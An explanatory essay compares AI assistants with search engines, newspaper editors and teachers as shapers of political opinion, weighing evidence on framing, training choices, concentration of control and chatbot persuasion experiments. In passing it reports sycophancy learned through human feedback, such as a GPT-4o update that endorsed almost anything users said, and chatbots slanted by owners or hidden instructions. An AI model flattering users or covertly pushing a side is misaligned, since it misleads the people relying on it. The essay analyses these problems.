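# How AI assistants differ from search engines, editors and teachers as shapers of opinion

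## Four sources of opinion and six ways they differ

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that writes its own answers to users' questions. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Its developer is the company that trains it and sets its rules of behaviour. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *Chatbots as a Source of Information?*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, cites Reuters Institute figures showing that the share of people using generative AI each week rose from 18 to 34 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Only a small but growing part of that use concerns political news.

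Search engines, the editors of newspapers and broadcasters, and teachers influenced people's opinions long before AI assistants did. All four are opinion-shapers, meaning that they affect what people believe or favour on public questions, whether or not anyone intends it. Researchers disagree about whether assistants are a new kind of influence or mostly an old kind in a more convenient form. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each source does with a question. One example is whether the minimum wage should rise, which voters in many countries argue about.

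### One question, four routes

Someone who types the question into a search engine gets a list of pages that other people wrote. According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, the company's software estimates what the searcher means, then looks for pages that contain the same or related words. It favours pages that show signs of quality, such as links from other prominent websites, and pages that load quickly on a phone. Location, past searches and settings can alter the order. The searcher might see a union's briefing, a think tank's report and a newspaper article, and can open two that contradict each other. Google states that it did not design these systems to judge a page's political leaning, but the results could still favour one side if the sites that attract the most links happen to lean that way.

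When a wage bill reaches parliament, a newspaper editor decides whether to cover it, on which page and at what length, before any reader asks about it. A reporter chooses whether to open with a cleaner who cannot pay the rent or with a café owner who may have to let someone go. Every reader then sees the same story under the paper's name, and an opinion column a few pages later may argue openly for one side.

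In school, a question such as the minimum wage comes up when the curriculum reaches it. An economics class might first study it on a supply-and-demand diagram, where a legal wage above the market level leads employers to hire fewer people. Later the class may study an employer with few local rivals for workers, where a higher legal wage need not reduce employment. Pupils interrupt, write essays and get them back with comments. The teacher usually does not choose the topics but does choose the examples and the tone, and learns over the year which pupils disagree with the first diagram.

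An assistant writes a single answer for one person at the moment they ask. The closest published example of such an answer is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, which it has since revised. For the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", the reply that OpenAI approves gives the case for (revenue for public services, fairness), then the case against (weaker investment, money moving abroad), and closes by saying that the decision involves weighing several aims. On the minimum wage, the same pattern would set higher pay for low earners against possible job losses and higher prices. If the user then adds "I run a café with six staff", the next reply will address their business.

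This even-handed reply is the default, which an assistant gives when nobody has told it to take a side or to persuade. A user can override it with one sentence. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", and the approved reply argues for taxes.

### Gatekeeping, agenda-setting, framing and persuasion

Communication researchers use the term "gatekeeping" for controlling what information reaches society. The definition that Wallace (2017) uses also includes controlling how social reality is portrayed, but that is easier to discuss separately, as framing. Gatekeeping theory began with mass media, but LibreTexts' *Gatekeeping* explains that it now covers face-to-face communication too, so it applies to teachers.

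Agenda-setting influences which issues people think about. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The agenda-setting function of mass media*, argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount and position of its newspaper coverage. A newspaper that runs wages on the front page for two weeks can make them an election issue without arguing that they should rise.

Framing is how a source presents an issue that already has people's attention. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text, to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which treated a civil war abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as its cause, condemned them and recommended support for the other side. The minimum wage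 can be framed in similar ways. One frame presents the problem as poverty among workers, the cause as employers' bargaining power, and the remedy as a higher legal wage. Another presents the problem as youth unemployment, the cause as the cost of hiring young people, and the remedy as leaving the minimum wage alone or topping up low pay through the tax system.

Framing overlaps with agenda-setting. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how their field moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of particular attributes of an issue, which is close to what Entman meant by framing.

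Entman also argued that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, and that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still pass on a dominant frame, because scattering opposing facts through a story does not give readers a second interpretation of it. Similarly, an assistant's reply about the minimum wage that weighs pay against jobs is balanced between two camps, but it limits the argument to those two effects. It may never raise whether governments should set wages at all, which is a live question in Sweden and Denmark, where unions and employers negotiate minimum pay and no law sets it.

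Persuasion, the most familiar of the four, is giving someone reasons or appeals to change their mind. Any of these activities can produce slant, a consistent lean toward one political side in what a source says, selects or leaves out.

Editors do all four, and persuade openly on their opinion pages. A search engine is mainly a gatekeeper, and its users get their framing from the top-ranked pages. Teachers and the authorities above them act as gatekeepers through the syllabus. They also frame, since a pupil who learned the diagram first may use it in every later argument about wages. Professional norms usually discourage teachers from campaigning in class. An assistant selects and frames within the same few paragraphs, and persuades if a user asks. It has less influence over the agenda because the user normally brings the topic.

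### Six dimensions

The four sources also differ in six ways that are the subject of most of the argument about assistants. Personalization is fitting answers or arguments to what a source knows or infers about the person. Conversation, also called interactivity, is the source's ability to reply to what the person has just said. Scale is the size of the audience. A point of control is a person or body that can decide on its own to change what a source tells its whole audience. The visibility of value choices is how easily the audience can notice that somebody made a choice. Trust covers the reasons people have for believing a source. With assistants, it includes anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as if it had a human mind, character or goodwill.

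| | Search engine | Editor | Teacher | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | Location, language, past searches, settings | One edition for all readers, with some reordering online | Adjusts to a class and to pupils the teacher knows | Wording of the question, earlier messages, stored memory, the user's own instructions |
| Conversation | None in the list of links; the user types a new query | Letters and comments, with few replies | Spoken, shared among a whole class | A reply to every message |
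| Scale | Billions of users for the largest | Thousands to millions per title | Tens to a few hundred pupils a year | Hundreds of millions of users for the largest |
| Points of control | One company ranks; many authors write | An editor and an owner for each title | An authority sets the syllabus; a teacher runs each room | One developer per model, plus businesses that adapt it |
| Visibility of value choices | Links and their order in view, exact ranking weights not | Named title and signed opinion pieces in view, rejected stories not | Syllabus and textbook in view, classroom remarks only to the class | Behaviour rules in view for some assistants, most training data not |
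| Trust and human manner | A page of links under other people's names | The reputation of a title and its writers | A known person who also gives the marks | Fluent, often first-person prose from a machine |

### From training data to answer

A newspaper reader can picture roughly how an editor's decision reaches the page. An AI assistant's developer makes choices at several stages, and a slant in the final answer could come from any of them. ALIA treats these choices together as a form of editorial control.

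The first stage is the training data, where a developer decides which books, websites, papers and forums the model learns from, and in what proportions. Nobody writes an opinion on the minimum wage at this stage, but if the collection holds more newspaper comment than labour economics, or more American text than Danish, that mix will shape the model's picture of the debate. ALIA notes that English-language text is over-represented, and that chatbots often rely on English sources even when the user asks in another language.

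The next stage is fine-tuning, further training that turns a text predictor into something that answers questions in a certain manner. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes answers, people rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The model learns the raters' tastes as well as their judgement. ALIA points out that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in spring 2025 after the model began endorsing almost anything users told it.

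Developers also fine-tune on written preferences. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long statement of the character and values the company wants its model to have. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), the company uses the document directly in training, to produce artificial training examples and to rank the model's responses. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes rewarding the model for responses that reflect a set of values, with one aim being to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour.

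Published behaviour rules, such as the constitution and the Model Spec, state the developer's aims. Some of OpenAI's rules are absolute, some can be changed only by the company, and many are defaults that a user, or a business that builds its own product on the model, may override. The rule that the assistant should take an objective point of view is a default. In OpenAI's example, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model complies, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person asking may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a stricter commitment for ChatGPT itself, where the company says it will never use its own hidden messages to compromise objectivity on purpose.

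Even a rule of neutrality requires judgement. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should answer factual questions from evidence and give context on moral questions without taking a stance. A debate over the minimum wage involves both, because economists can study whether a given rise would reduce employment, but whether better pay justifies some lost jobs is a moral question. Somebody, or some process in training, has to decide where the factual question ends. The models should also give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its support in evidence, but a widely accepted view can have weak evidence. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully match the rules, which it usually writes for a point up to three months ahead, and that the rules don't cover the whole product, where features such as memory and custom instructions can also shape an answer.

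The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages and that the user normally does not see. Fortune (2025) called it Claude's "always-on instructions" and reported that Anthropic had rewritten it to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. The new instructions also included using neutral terms and being able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating an opposing view so well that its supporters would recognise it as their own. A developer can edit these instructions without retraining the model, and the change applies to every new conversation.

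Live web retrieval is the last stage. A model's training data ends at a certain date, so for later events the assistant runs a search, reads some of the results and writes from them. The developer influences when this happens and which pages the assistant can reach. In Anthropic's tests before the 2026 US midterm elections, its two models ran a search for 92 and 95 per cent of questions about the vote. If a user asked about a wage bill that parliament debated yesterday, nearly all the specifics in the answer would come from this stage, and most of them from journalists.

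### How the sources feed one another

The four columns of the table are therefore less separate than they look. Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, found that answers from two AI search tools in June 2023 relied heavily on news, business and digital media sites. Those tools have changed a great deal since, but assistants still depend on reporting done by others. According to ALIA, publishers fear that readers satisfied with the summary will stop visiting their sites, which would cut the income that pays for the reporting.

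Search engines have meanwhile begun to write their own answers. Google now shows AI Overviews, which are short generated summaries, above its links. Its AI Mode is close to being an assistant. It breaks a query into many related searches, writes a single response with supporting links and accepts follow-up questions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). Google's chief executive presented the two features as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users* (Chow, 2026) reported that the company was making it easier to move from results into conversation.

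Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode have very different reach. Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026). AI Mode accounted for 6.8 per cent of searches in October, according to the analytics firm Similarweb (Goodwin, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, 2026). So a person who looks up the minimum wage on Google may read a machine-written summary of several newspapers without deciding to consult an assistant, and may absorb one newspaper's framing without opening it.

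## The case that assistants are a stronger and more concentrated influence

A number of scholars and journalists think that assistants will have more power over political opinion than search engines, editors or teachers have had. Some of them worry mostly about what a conversation with a machine does to the person at the keyboard. Others worry about who owns the machine. The two worries often turn up in the same article, but they need different evidence. In its strongest form the argument has six premises:

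1. An assistant gives one composed answer, where a search engine gives a list.
2. It replies to each doubt that the user raises.
3. People trust it to be impartial.
4. Users cannot see the value choices behind its answers.
5. One of a few companies runs it.
6. That company can change it for every user at once.

Assistants may be a stronger influence than other sources, in that consulting one changes a person's opinion more than taking the same question elsewhere would. They compose the answer, reply to the user, are trusted, and make choices the user doesn't see. Their influence may also be more concentrated, with fewer people able to decide what a large audience hears, because a few companies own the assistants and can change every user's answers at once.

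Assistants could be a stronger influence without being a more concentrated one, or the reverse. Suppose a country has a hundred assistants, each with a different owner and an equal share of the population as users, and each able to move its users by five points on a 0 to 100 scale of support for a higher minimum wage. If the owners' leanings are unrelated, most of the pushes cancel, and the country's average opinion typically shifts by about half a point. A single assistant that everyone uses and that can move people by only one point would shift the average about twice as far, in a direction that one owner picks. The number of owners isn't all that matters, though, because if all hundred leaned the same way, the average would shift by the full five points.

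### The effect on one person

A searcher with a list of links has to open some of them, notice where they disagree and decide whom to believe. Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey (2025), in *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency*, argued that this effort may help people find reliable information, even though they dislike it, and that Google's AI Overviews remove the effort. Users now get "a single, pre-digested verdict" instead of competing pages. The summaries also tend to drop qualifiers such as "might" and "may", and an answer that looks complete gives readers little reason to check it.

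For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025, and compared Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary results. The AI answers were less varied in every category of question and sent readers to little-visited websites less often. Aral and colleagues also cite a Pew analysis of American searches, in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits when a summary appeared and in 15 per cent when none did.

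That is a drop of nearly half, but from a low base. Even without a summary, people clicked on no ordinary result in 85 per cent of visits, and someone who reads only the top few lines of a results page was already getting close to one answer. Google disputed the decline in August 2025, saying total clicks from search had held steady over the year, though it gave few details. The premise would fail if people who see a list take in no more viewpoints than people who read a summary.

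Someone writing a leaflet on the minimum wage has to guess which objections readers will have, whereas an assistant can learn them from the user's replies. If a café owner mentions having six staff and thin margins, the assistant can address that concern in its next message. This advantage is spreading to search. Silva (2026), in *Google’s ‘New Era for AI Search’ May Threaten Democracy*, reports that Google's AI Mode can now also draw on a user's Gmail when it replies.

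Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots can sway voters in experiments, but a good pamphlet can too. The case that assistants are a stronger influence depends on conversation persuading people more than the same arguments on a page. Otherwise, the replies add little beyond convenience. The direction of the effect is also in some doubt. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI search tool with an opinionated tone tended to reinforce what users already thought. An assistant that does this could still be a strong influence, but it would harden opinions more than change them.

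The evidence that people trust assistants to be impartial is weaker. To explain why a chatbot's facts persuade better than a person's, Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that she suspects people see humans as more fallible than machines. In an earlier experiment, Aral and colleagues found that adding links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented, and that the effect was larger among people with less education. Neither Fisher's suspicion nor this experiment shows that people trust an assistant more than their newspaper or their old economics teacher. A direct test would attribute the same argument to different sources. If readers discounted it as heavily when it came from an assistant as when it came from a party newspaper, the premise that they trust assistants to be impartial would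 be wrong. That trust may also weaken with time, since Fisher's research suggests that people who know more about how AI models work are less susceptible to their influence.

Hidden value choices strengthen an influence because readers can only correct for a slant they know about. Someone who reads a conservative paper's editorial on wages knows roughly what to expect. Pattison and colleagues describe two obstacles to knowing the slant of a generated answer. The first is technical, because even researchers who understand how language models work in general cannot say why a particular answer includes one fact and omits another. The second is commercial, because the companies keep their data and much of their testing private.

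Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, concede that newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias were never neutral, but argue that readers could at least see the source and identify the institution making the judgement. The claimed difference is one of degree, since newspaper readers never see the stories an editor rejected, and some developers publish rules for how their assistants should behave. The claim would be false if ordinary readers could spot a slant in an assistant's answers as reliably as in a newspaper article.

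### The reach of one company

In January 2026 people on the social network X saw footage of explosions in Venezuela and asked Grok why the United States was bombing the country, hours before President Trump announced the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Gary Marcus and Damon Beres discussed this episode in an Atlantic article, which beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots* extracts at length. They argue that technology companies used to deliver information through search engines and social media, and now also shape the information itself, including "which facts are included and which are not". They point out that even when an assistant cites journalists, its owner can still affect how it presents events. They also mention Grok's false claims about a "white genocide", and the pictures of racially diverse Nazis that Gemini produced because Google had directed it to prioritise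 diversity.

Most writers who make this argument start with Elon Musk, who owns both Grok and X. Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, notes that X users routinely ask Grok in public whether a post is true, and that its replies circulate like any other post. In November 2025 Grok called Musk a better role model than Jesus Christ. Musk said that users had tricked it. Kirschenbaum thinks the explanation hardly matters, because either way somebody was able to manipulate the answers. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, discusses Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia Musk launched in 2025. She notes that critics of Wikipedia used to complain to its editors, but an owner with a language model can build a rival with "your own definition of what counts as a fact".

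But Grok is a weak example of concentration because it has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Kirschenbaum accepts this and calls Grok one of the blunter weapons available. The greater worry is an assistant with a larger audience and a less conspicuous owner. People on the right share that worry. In *Invisible Steering*, a column for the conservative Patriot Post, Douglas (2026) recalls how social media platforms removed posts about COVID-19 and election integrity, and warns that the next wave of speech control may be part of systems people use every day.

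Aral and colleagues report that Google had 92 per cent of AI search traffic in August 2025, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek shared the other 8 per cent. They count Google's search engine as an AI service, so the figure is better evidence about search than about assistants. The premise that influence is concentrated in a few companies would be false if users were spread over many separately trained models, and it would matter less if most people compared several models.

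There is better evidence that one company can change answers everywhere at once. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 1 per cent of the Covid queries that Aral and colleagues ran in 2024, and for 66 per cent of the same queries in 2025. Aral and colleagues connect the jump to an executive order on free speech that Trump signed on the first day of his second term. Two snapshots a year apart cannot establish that the order caused the jump, but they do show that the change came from Google, because the queries were identical.

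Klonick and DiResta describe a faster change. The analytics company Promptwatch found that the discussion site Reddit supplied 3.83 per cent of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers through late July and early August 2026. In mid-August the share averaged 0.52 per cent over four days, and most of the fall happened within a week. OpenAI gave no explanation. After a similar drop in September 2025, outside analysts spent weeks looking for the cause, and one leading theory was that Google had altered an obscure search setting. If so, a decision at Google changed ChatGPT's answers.

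The premise that a developer can change answers for everyone would be false if its changes barely affected what assistants say about political questions, or if users noticed and left. The Reddit episode doesn't settle either point, because assistants can cite one website less often without changing the political lean of their answers.

One recent case suggests that developers may not fully control this influence. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by The Washington Post before the American midterm elections. ChatGPT cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 22 per cent of its election answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 per cent. Anthropic's Claude relied on established voter guides at first, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. Ben Torres Ezrick built the site with AI and runs it.

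An outsider with no stake in any developer can affect what several assistants tell people. This counts against the idea that a few companies alone decide what assistants say, but it does little to show that the influence is dispersed, because one person reached the audiences of three assistants through a single website. For the same reach, a newspaper editor would have had to persuade the editors of several rival papers.

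One argument is that concentration matters even if the answers are mostly good, because sources with separate owners correct one another. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, makes this argument about intermediaries, the people and institutions that pass on knowledge to citizens who cannot check it themselves. It favours many human intermediaries who contest each other's claims over a central system that treats AI as the superior judge. On this view, a single assistant could be more accurate than any one newspaper and still leave the public worse off, because fewer people would be in a position to notice its mistakes.

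### Influence that nobody chose

In the Musk and Ballot Brief cases, somebody wanted to affect what people read, but much of an assistant's influence is probably unintended. Training text over-represents English and favours majority viewpoints, as Pattison and colleagues observe. An assistant can therefore lean toward those viewpoints even if no one prefers them.

Klonick and DiResta use "invisible source skew" to describe the effect of routine business decisions about which sources an assistant retrieves, maintains or learns from. One of their examples is Google's $10 million winning bid, in a bankruptcy auction, for the internal data of the defunct Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails. The sale was not final when they wrote. A healthy company is unlikely to sell such records, so the business correspondence used in training may come disproportionately from businesses that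 failed. They do not claim that these emails would lead a model to treat every company as similar to Spirit. Another example is Grokipedia, which other AI systems have continued to cite although it seems to have stopped updating its articles in April 2026.

In *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (2024), the media scholar John Wihbey describes how influence that people did not choose could damage a democracy. Elections and public debate rest on the assumption that citizens bring opinions of their own, which Wihbey calls "organic", meaning that machines have not substantially shaped them. Developers who try to fit their models to human values make the same assumption. But if assistants help form those values, a model that matches them perfectly is partly matching itself. Wihbey connects this to an older idea in social science, that the most entrenched kind of power shapes what people want.

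Assistants can entrench existing views through a feedback loop. A model learns from what people have written, so it lacks what they have not yet expressed, such as practical knowledge that no one has put into words or opinions that people keep quiet until they see others share them. People consult the model, form views partly from its answers, and write things that later models learn from. Wihbey calls the danger "epistemic capture or lock-in". For example, if most existing text presents the minimum wage as a question of pay against jobs, assistants will tend to present it that way, and so will the essays and articles that people write with their help. This would make it harder for a new way of seeing the question to get started.

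Wihbey illustrates this with an imaginary AI news service in a region that has lost its newspapers. The service is fairly reliable, somewhat dull and programmed to be fair, but it still decides what counts as important. Residents react to its coverage, it reports on their reactions, and after a while it is hard to tell what they would have cared about without it.

One objection is that human journalists also fall back on familiar framings and report on a public that their own work has shaped. Wihbey accepts that journalists are biased but calls this "in some ways beside the point", since the question is whether machines fit human values. Journalists' bias does matter, though, when comparing assistants with editors. A better reply is that a country's newspapers have separate owners and staff who meet people in person, whereas many assistants and news services could run on the same few models.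 That reply depends on concentration, so the loop is not a separate argument that assistants have a stronger influence.

The account also dates from April 2024, and assistants now search the web for recent events far more often, so they depend less on old text. But some of what they find is also AI-written, as with Grokipedia and the Ballot Brief. If new political ideas spread as quickly among heavy users of assistants as among everyone else, that would be evidence against lock-in.

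The argument doesn't depend on intent, though intent affects who deserves blame and what a remedy would look like. A skewed training set can move a user's opinion as far as an owner's deliberate choice can. The argument also doesn't require that any developer has misused its position, only that developers have the capacity to influence opinion. A company with no political aims today could get a new owner or face a government that wants something from it, and a government would have few companies to pressure. NextDraft's *Q and A-holes*, commenting on the Atlantic article, asked what would happen if the American administration disliked how Meta's chatbot answered a question about one of its policies.

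The argument is about developers' capacity to influence opinion, so tests that find an assistant's default answers even-handed do not refute it. A critic would have to show that the capacity is missing, for example that a developer trying to change its users' views on the minimum wage would sway them no more than a newspaper sways its readers, or would lose them to a rival. Defenders need evidence too, because capacity is a reason for precaution but does not show that anyone's opinion has changed. Klonick and DiResta document a change in ChatGPT's sources that could have reached hundreds of millions of people, but they offer no evidence that it changed any of those people's views.

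## The case that the differences are overstated

Sceptics think such evidence is missing because AI does little to change people's opinions. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez predict that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits and do little to change how they understand politics. They expect most people to go on consuming little political news even if nearly everyone uses AI, and they think it will remain difficult to change a whole public's opinions lastingly. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay had reached much the same view in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

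Simon and Altay wrote mostly about fake videos and campaign messages, after a year in which many commentators had expected AI to wreck elections. The fakes turned out to be rare. Of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages that researchers examined in India, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content, and the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 confirmed viral cases in the British general election of 2024. These counts are weak evidence about assistants, because they leave out what chatbots told their users. Simon and Altay accept that the record rules out only strong effects, and that subtler ones would be harder to detect. Their general account of why opinions are hard to change is more useful for judging assistants.

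### Why opinions are hard to move

Most people don't care much about politics. Someone who skips every article about the minimum wage is unlikely to ask a chatbot about it, and in the 2025 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7 per cent of people used AI to get news. Granka, then working at Stanford and Google, made a similar point about search engines in *The Politics of Search* (2010). A television viewer waiting for a comedy may sit through the headlines, but people see search results only if they want the information enough to type a query. This limits how many people an assistant can influence, though not how much it can change the views of those who do ask.

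People bring their political loyalties to conversations with AI assistants. Party attachment often forms early in life, and Simon and Altay describe it as a filter for whatever people hear later. In one study they cite, repeated exposure to Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. They also suggest that growing close to an AI companion is unlikely to change someone's politics, since years with a partner rarely do. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because research on couples mostly finds that people pick partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to argue about. Most people presumably pick an assistant for help with emails or homework, without thinking about its politics.

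Recent experiments give the argument from loyalty mixed support. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about a misconception they held on economic policy. Attacks on the chatbot's neutrality made it less persuasive. If politicians keep describing chatbots as partisan, more users may come to discount them as they discount the other side's newspaper.

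But people could be persuaded despite their loyalties. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary, discusses other experiments in which researchers instructed chatbots to improve people's opinion of a national candidate. The chatbots had the least effect in the highly polarized United States, but the people they persuaded had started out opposed to the candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in one such study, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

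The effects of persuasion also tend to fade. Simon and Altay accept that people adjust their views a little toward new information, but say that the adjustment rarely lasts, especially in politics. Bailey and Torres call the shifts in the recent chatbot studies durable. Both claims could be true, since a shift could last for weeks in an experiment and still be gone by election day.

However, people can use an assistant repeatedly, and repetition might renew the effect. In response, Simon and Altay cite a field experiment in which an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months barely influenced 1.7 million voters. They add that repeating a claim stops making it more believable when people distrust the source. This second point may not apply to assistants, because the writers who worry about assistants think people do trust them.

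Assistants also compete with everything else people read and hear. Simon and Altay concede that a chatbot gives a single answer, while a search engine gives a page of results to choose from, and that chatbots can sound as certain when they are wrong as when they are right. But friends and relatives get things wrong too, and people mostly cope by checking what they hear against what they know and considering who told them. An analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants from 40 countries found that people are good at spotting false news and that their usual mistake is to doubt true news. This skill is less useful against slant, because an answer can mislead by omission without saying anything false.

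Nyhan and colleagues' central prediction is that assistants will reinforce the views people already hold. People look for material that suits them. For example, those with unfavourable views of vaccines visit vaccine-sceptical websites more often. Simon and Altay expect an AI companion to match its user's politics more than change them. They grant that this could be a problem in itself, but point out that it already happens among friends. This is a reason to doubt that assistants' influence is new, but it doesn't show that the influence is harmless.

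Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, complicate the worry about echo chambers with a mathematical model of AI advice. In the model, political distortion does the least damage when a person's preferences and factual beliefs favor the same policy, and the most when they conflict. For example, a voter might want cleaners to earn more but suspect that a higher minimum wage would put some of them out of work. If the model is right, slanted advice harms voters like this more than it harms committed partisans.

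### The exception for states

Nyhan and colleagues do expect AI to help governments and groups with few resources, because monitoring people and producing content will no longer take a large staff. The Ballot Brief, the AI-built site that several assistants cited before the American midterms, looks like an example. They also make an exception for states that control the development of AI, which could build their preferred account of events into the technology.

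This exception is consistent with their scepticism, because several of the reasons for doubt assume a free society. A state that controls the assistant will often control newspapers and textbooks too, leaving its citizens few independent sources to check an answer against and perhaps no rival assistant. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic countries for a related reason. Where a regime has largely fixed an election in advance, AI can do little to change the result, though they allow that it could strengthen the usual tools of repression.

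In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, researchers report that foreign governments' control of their own media also affects what American models write. They have no evidence that governments have influenced the models deliberately, but they expect governments to try, and they call for more openness about training data.

Simon and Altay cannot rule out that a company will steer its own model to please politicians or for its own political reasons. They expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts, and they expect the public and regulators to respond. Grok's odder answers did draw attention quickly. But an analytics company noticed the fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit because it was counting them, and a small, steady slant on wages or immigration would be harder to notice than either.

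### The earlier alarm about search engines

Sceptics can also point out that scholars raised a similar alarm a quarter of a century ago. Introna and Nissenbaum (2000), in *Shaping the Web*, warned that search engines systematically left out some websites and promoted others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality* summarised their worry as a web that favoured popular, wealthy and powerful sites. Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that the market would correct this, because searchers would click on the first useful result and search engines would cater to mass tastes. They wanted public oversight of search engines and wanted companies to disclose their ranking rules.

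Eric Goldman, a law professor, agreed in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* (2006) that search engines were biased. InformIT's shorter version of the essay describes them as media companies whose staff make editorial choices about which pages to include and how much weight to give each ranking factor, while automation gives the results "a veneer of objectivity". But a list has to put something first, and Goldman thought the bias was a useful result of companies arranging pages to suit their users. He expected competition to limit abuse, because people who got irrelevant results would lose confidence in the search engine. He also expected personalized search to end the advantage of the top position.

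By 2010 search engines had developed without either of the remedies that Introna and Nissenbaum wanted. Granka thought that competition was working. More than 60 per cent of searchers used more than one search engine, and when experimenters reversed the order of the ten results, people spent longer on the page and clicked further down. Granka also observed that researchers had not identified specific problems caused by biased rankings, apart from censorship in totalitarian states. As a Google researcher, Granka had a stake in the matter, but the challenge was fair, and Nyhan and colleagues now make much the same exception.

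Goldman's appeal to competition has held up less well. In *“Revisiting Search Engine Bias” Article Now Online* (2011), Goldman acknowledged that Google dominated the industry and that competition did not completely answer the worry that people don't know which results they are missing. In *Bias in Search Results?*, Edelman (2011) argued that Google's dominance justified regulation.

For years Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches, according to the US Department of Justice. In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had broken antitrust law to protect its monopoly. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, described how it had paid billions to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.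 Serious competition eventually came from AI assistants. Fortune reported Mehta's view that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", because investors who had avoided search were putting very large sums into the new technology.

The debate over search rankings is a good reason to discount confident predictions that a new technology will capture public opinion. Introna and Nissenbaum were largely right to distrust the market, but a decade later researchers still could not say what harm the rankings had done. That is weaker evidence that the rankings were harmless than it seems, because nearly everyone used search engines by then and few non-users were left for comparison.

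The evidence from search engines is also an unreliable guide to assistants. In the experiments with reversed results, people could recover because the better pages were still listed lower down. An assistant's user has at most a few cited links to check. Competition discourages faults that users can see. An assistant that keeps getting dates wrong will lose users to a better one, but people who don't know that an answer on the minimum wage left out an argument have no reason to switch.

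### Small effects that point the same way

Even if assistants rarely change anyone's opinion much, small shifts could matter if they all went in the same direction. Suppose a country has 30 million voters, and a tenth of them ask an assistant about an election. If a consistent lean in the answers makes one in a hundred of those people switch from one main party to the other, 30,000 voters change sides. The gap between the parties moves by 60,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. That would decide only a very close election, and an ordinary opinion poll could not detect it. But the same lean would also affect the next election, and opinions on questions that never go to a vote.

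The 3.9-point shift toward Harris came from a chatbot instructed to favour one candidate, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot without such instructions would shift opinion. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two historical events, including the Seattle General Strike of 1919. The researchers found that bias a model had absorbed from its training text could influence readers' opinions, even when the model had no instruction to take a side. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they might share such a bias.

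The absence of a catastrophe in the 2024 elections does not settle the question either. Linzer and Harper (2025) warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* that it "should not be mistaken for stability".

This reply is based on small individual shifts, so the argument that loyalties limit them does little to weaken it. The fading of those shifts also matters less if users keep returning to an assistant with the same lean. Low interest in politics still matters because it limits how many people ask. If only one voter in a hundred consulted an assistant about the election, the gap in the example would move by 6,000 votes instead of 60,000. Other sources help offset the assistant's lean if they lean differently, which is less likely when newspapers and search pages rely on the same few models.

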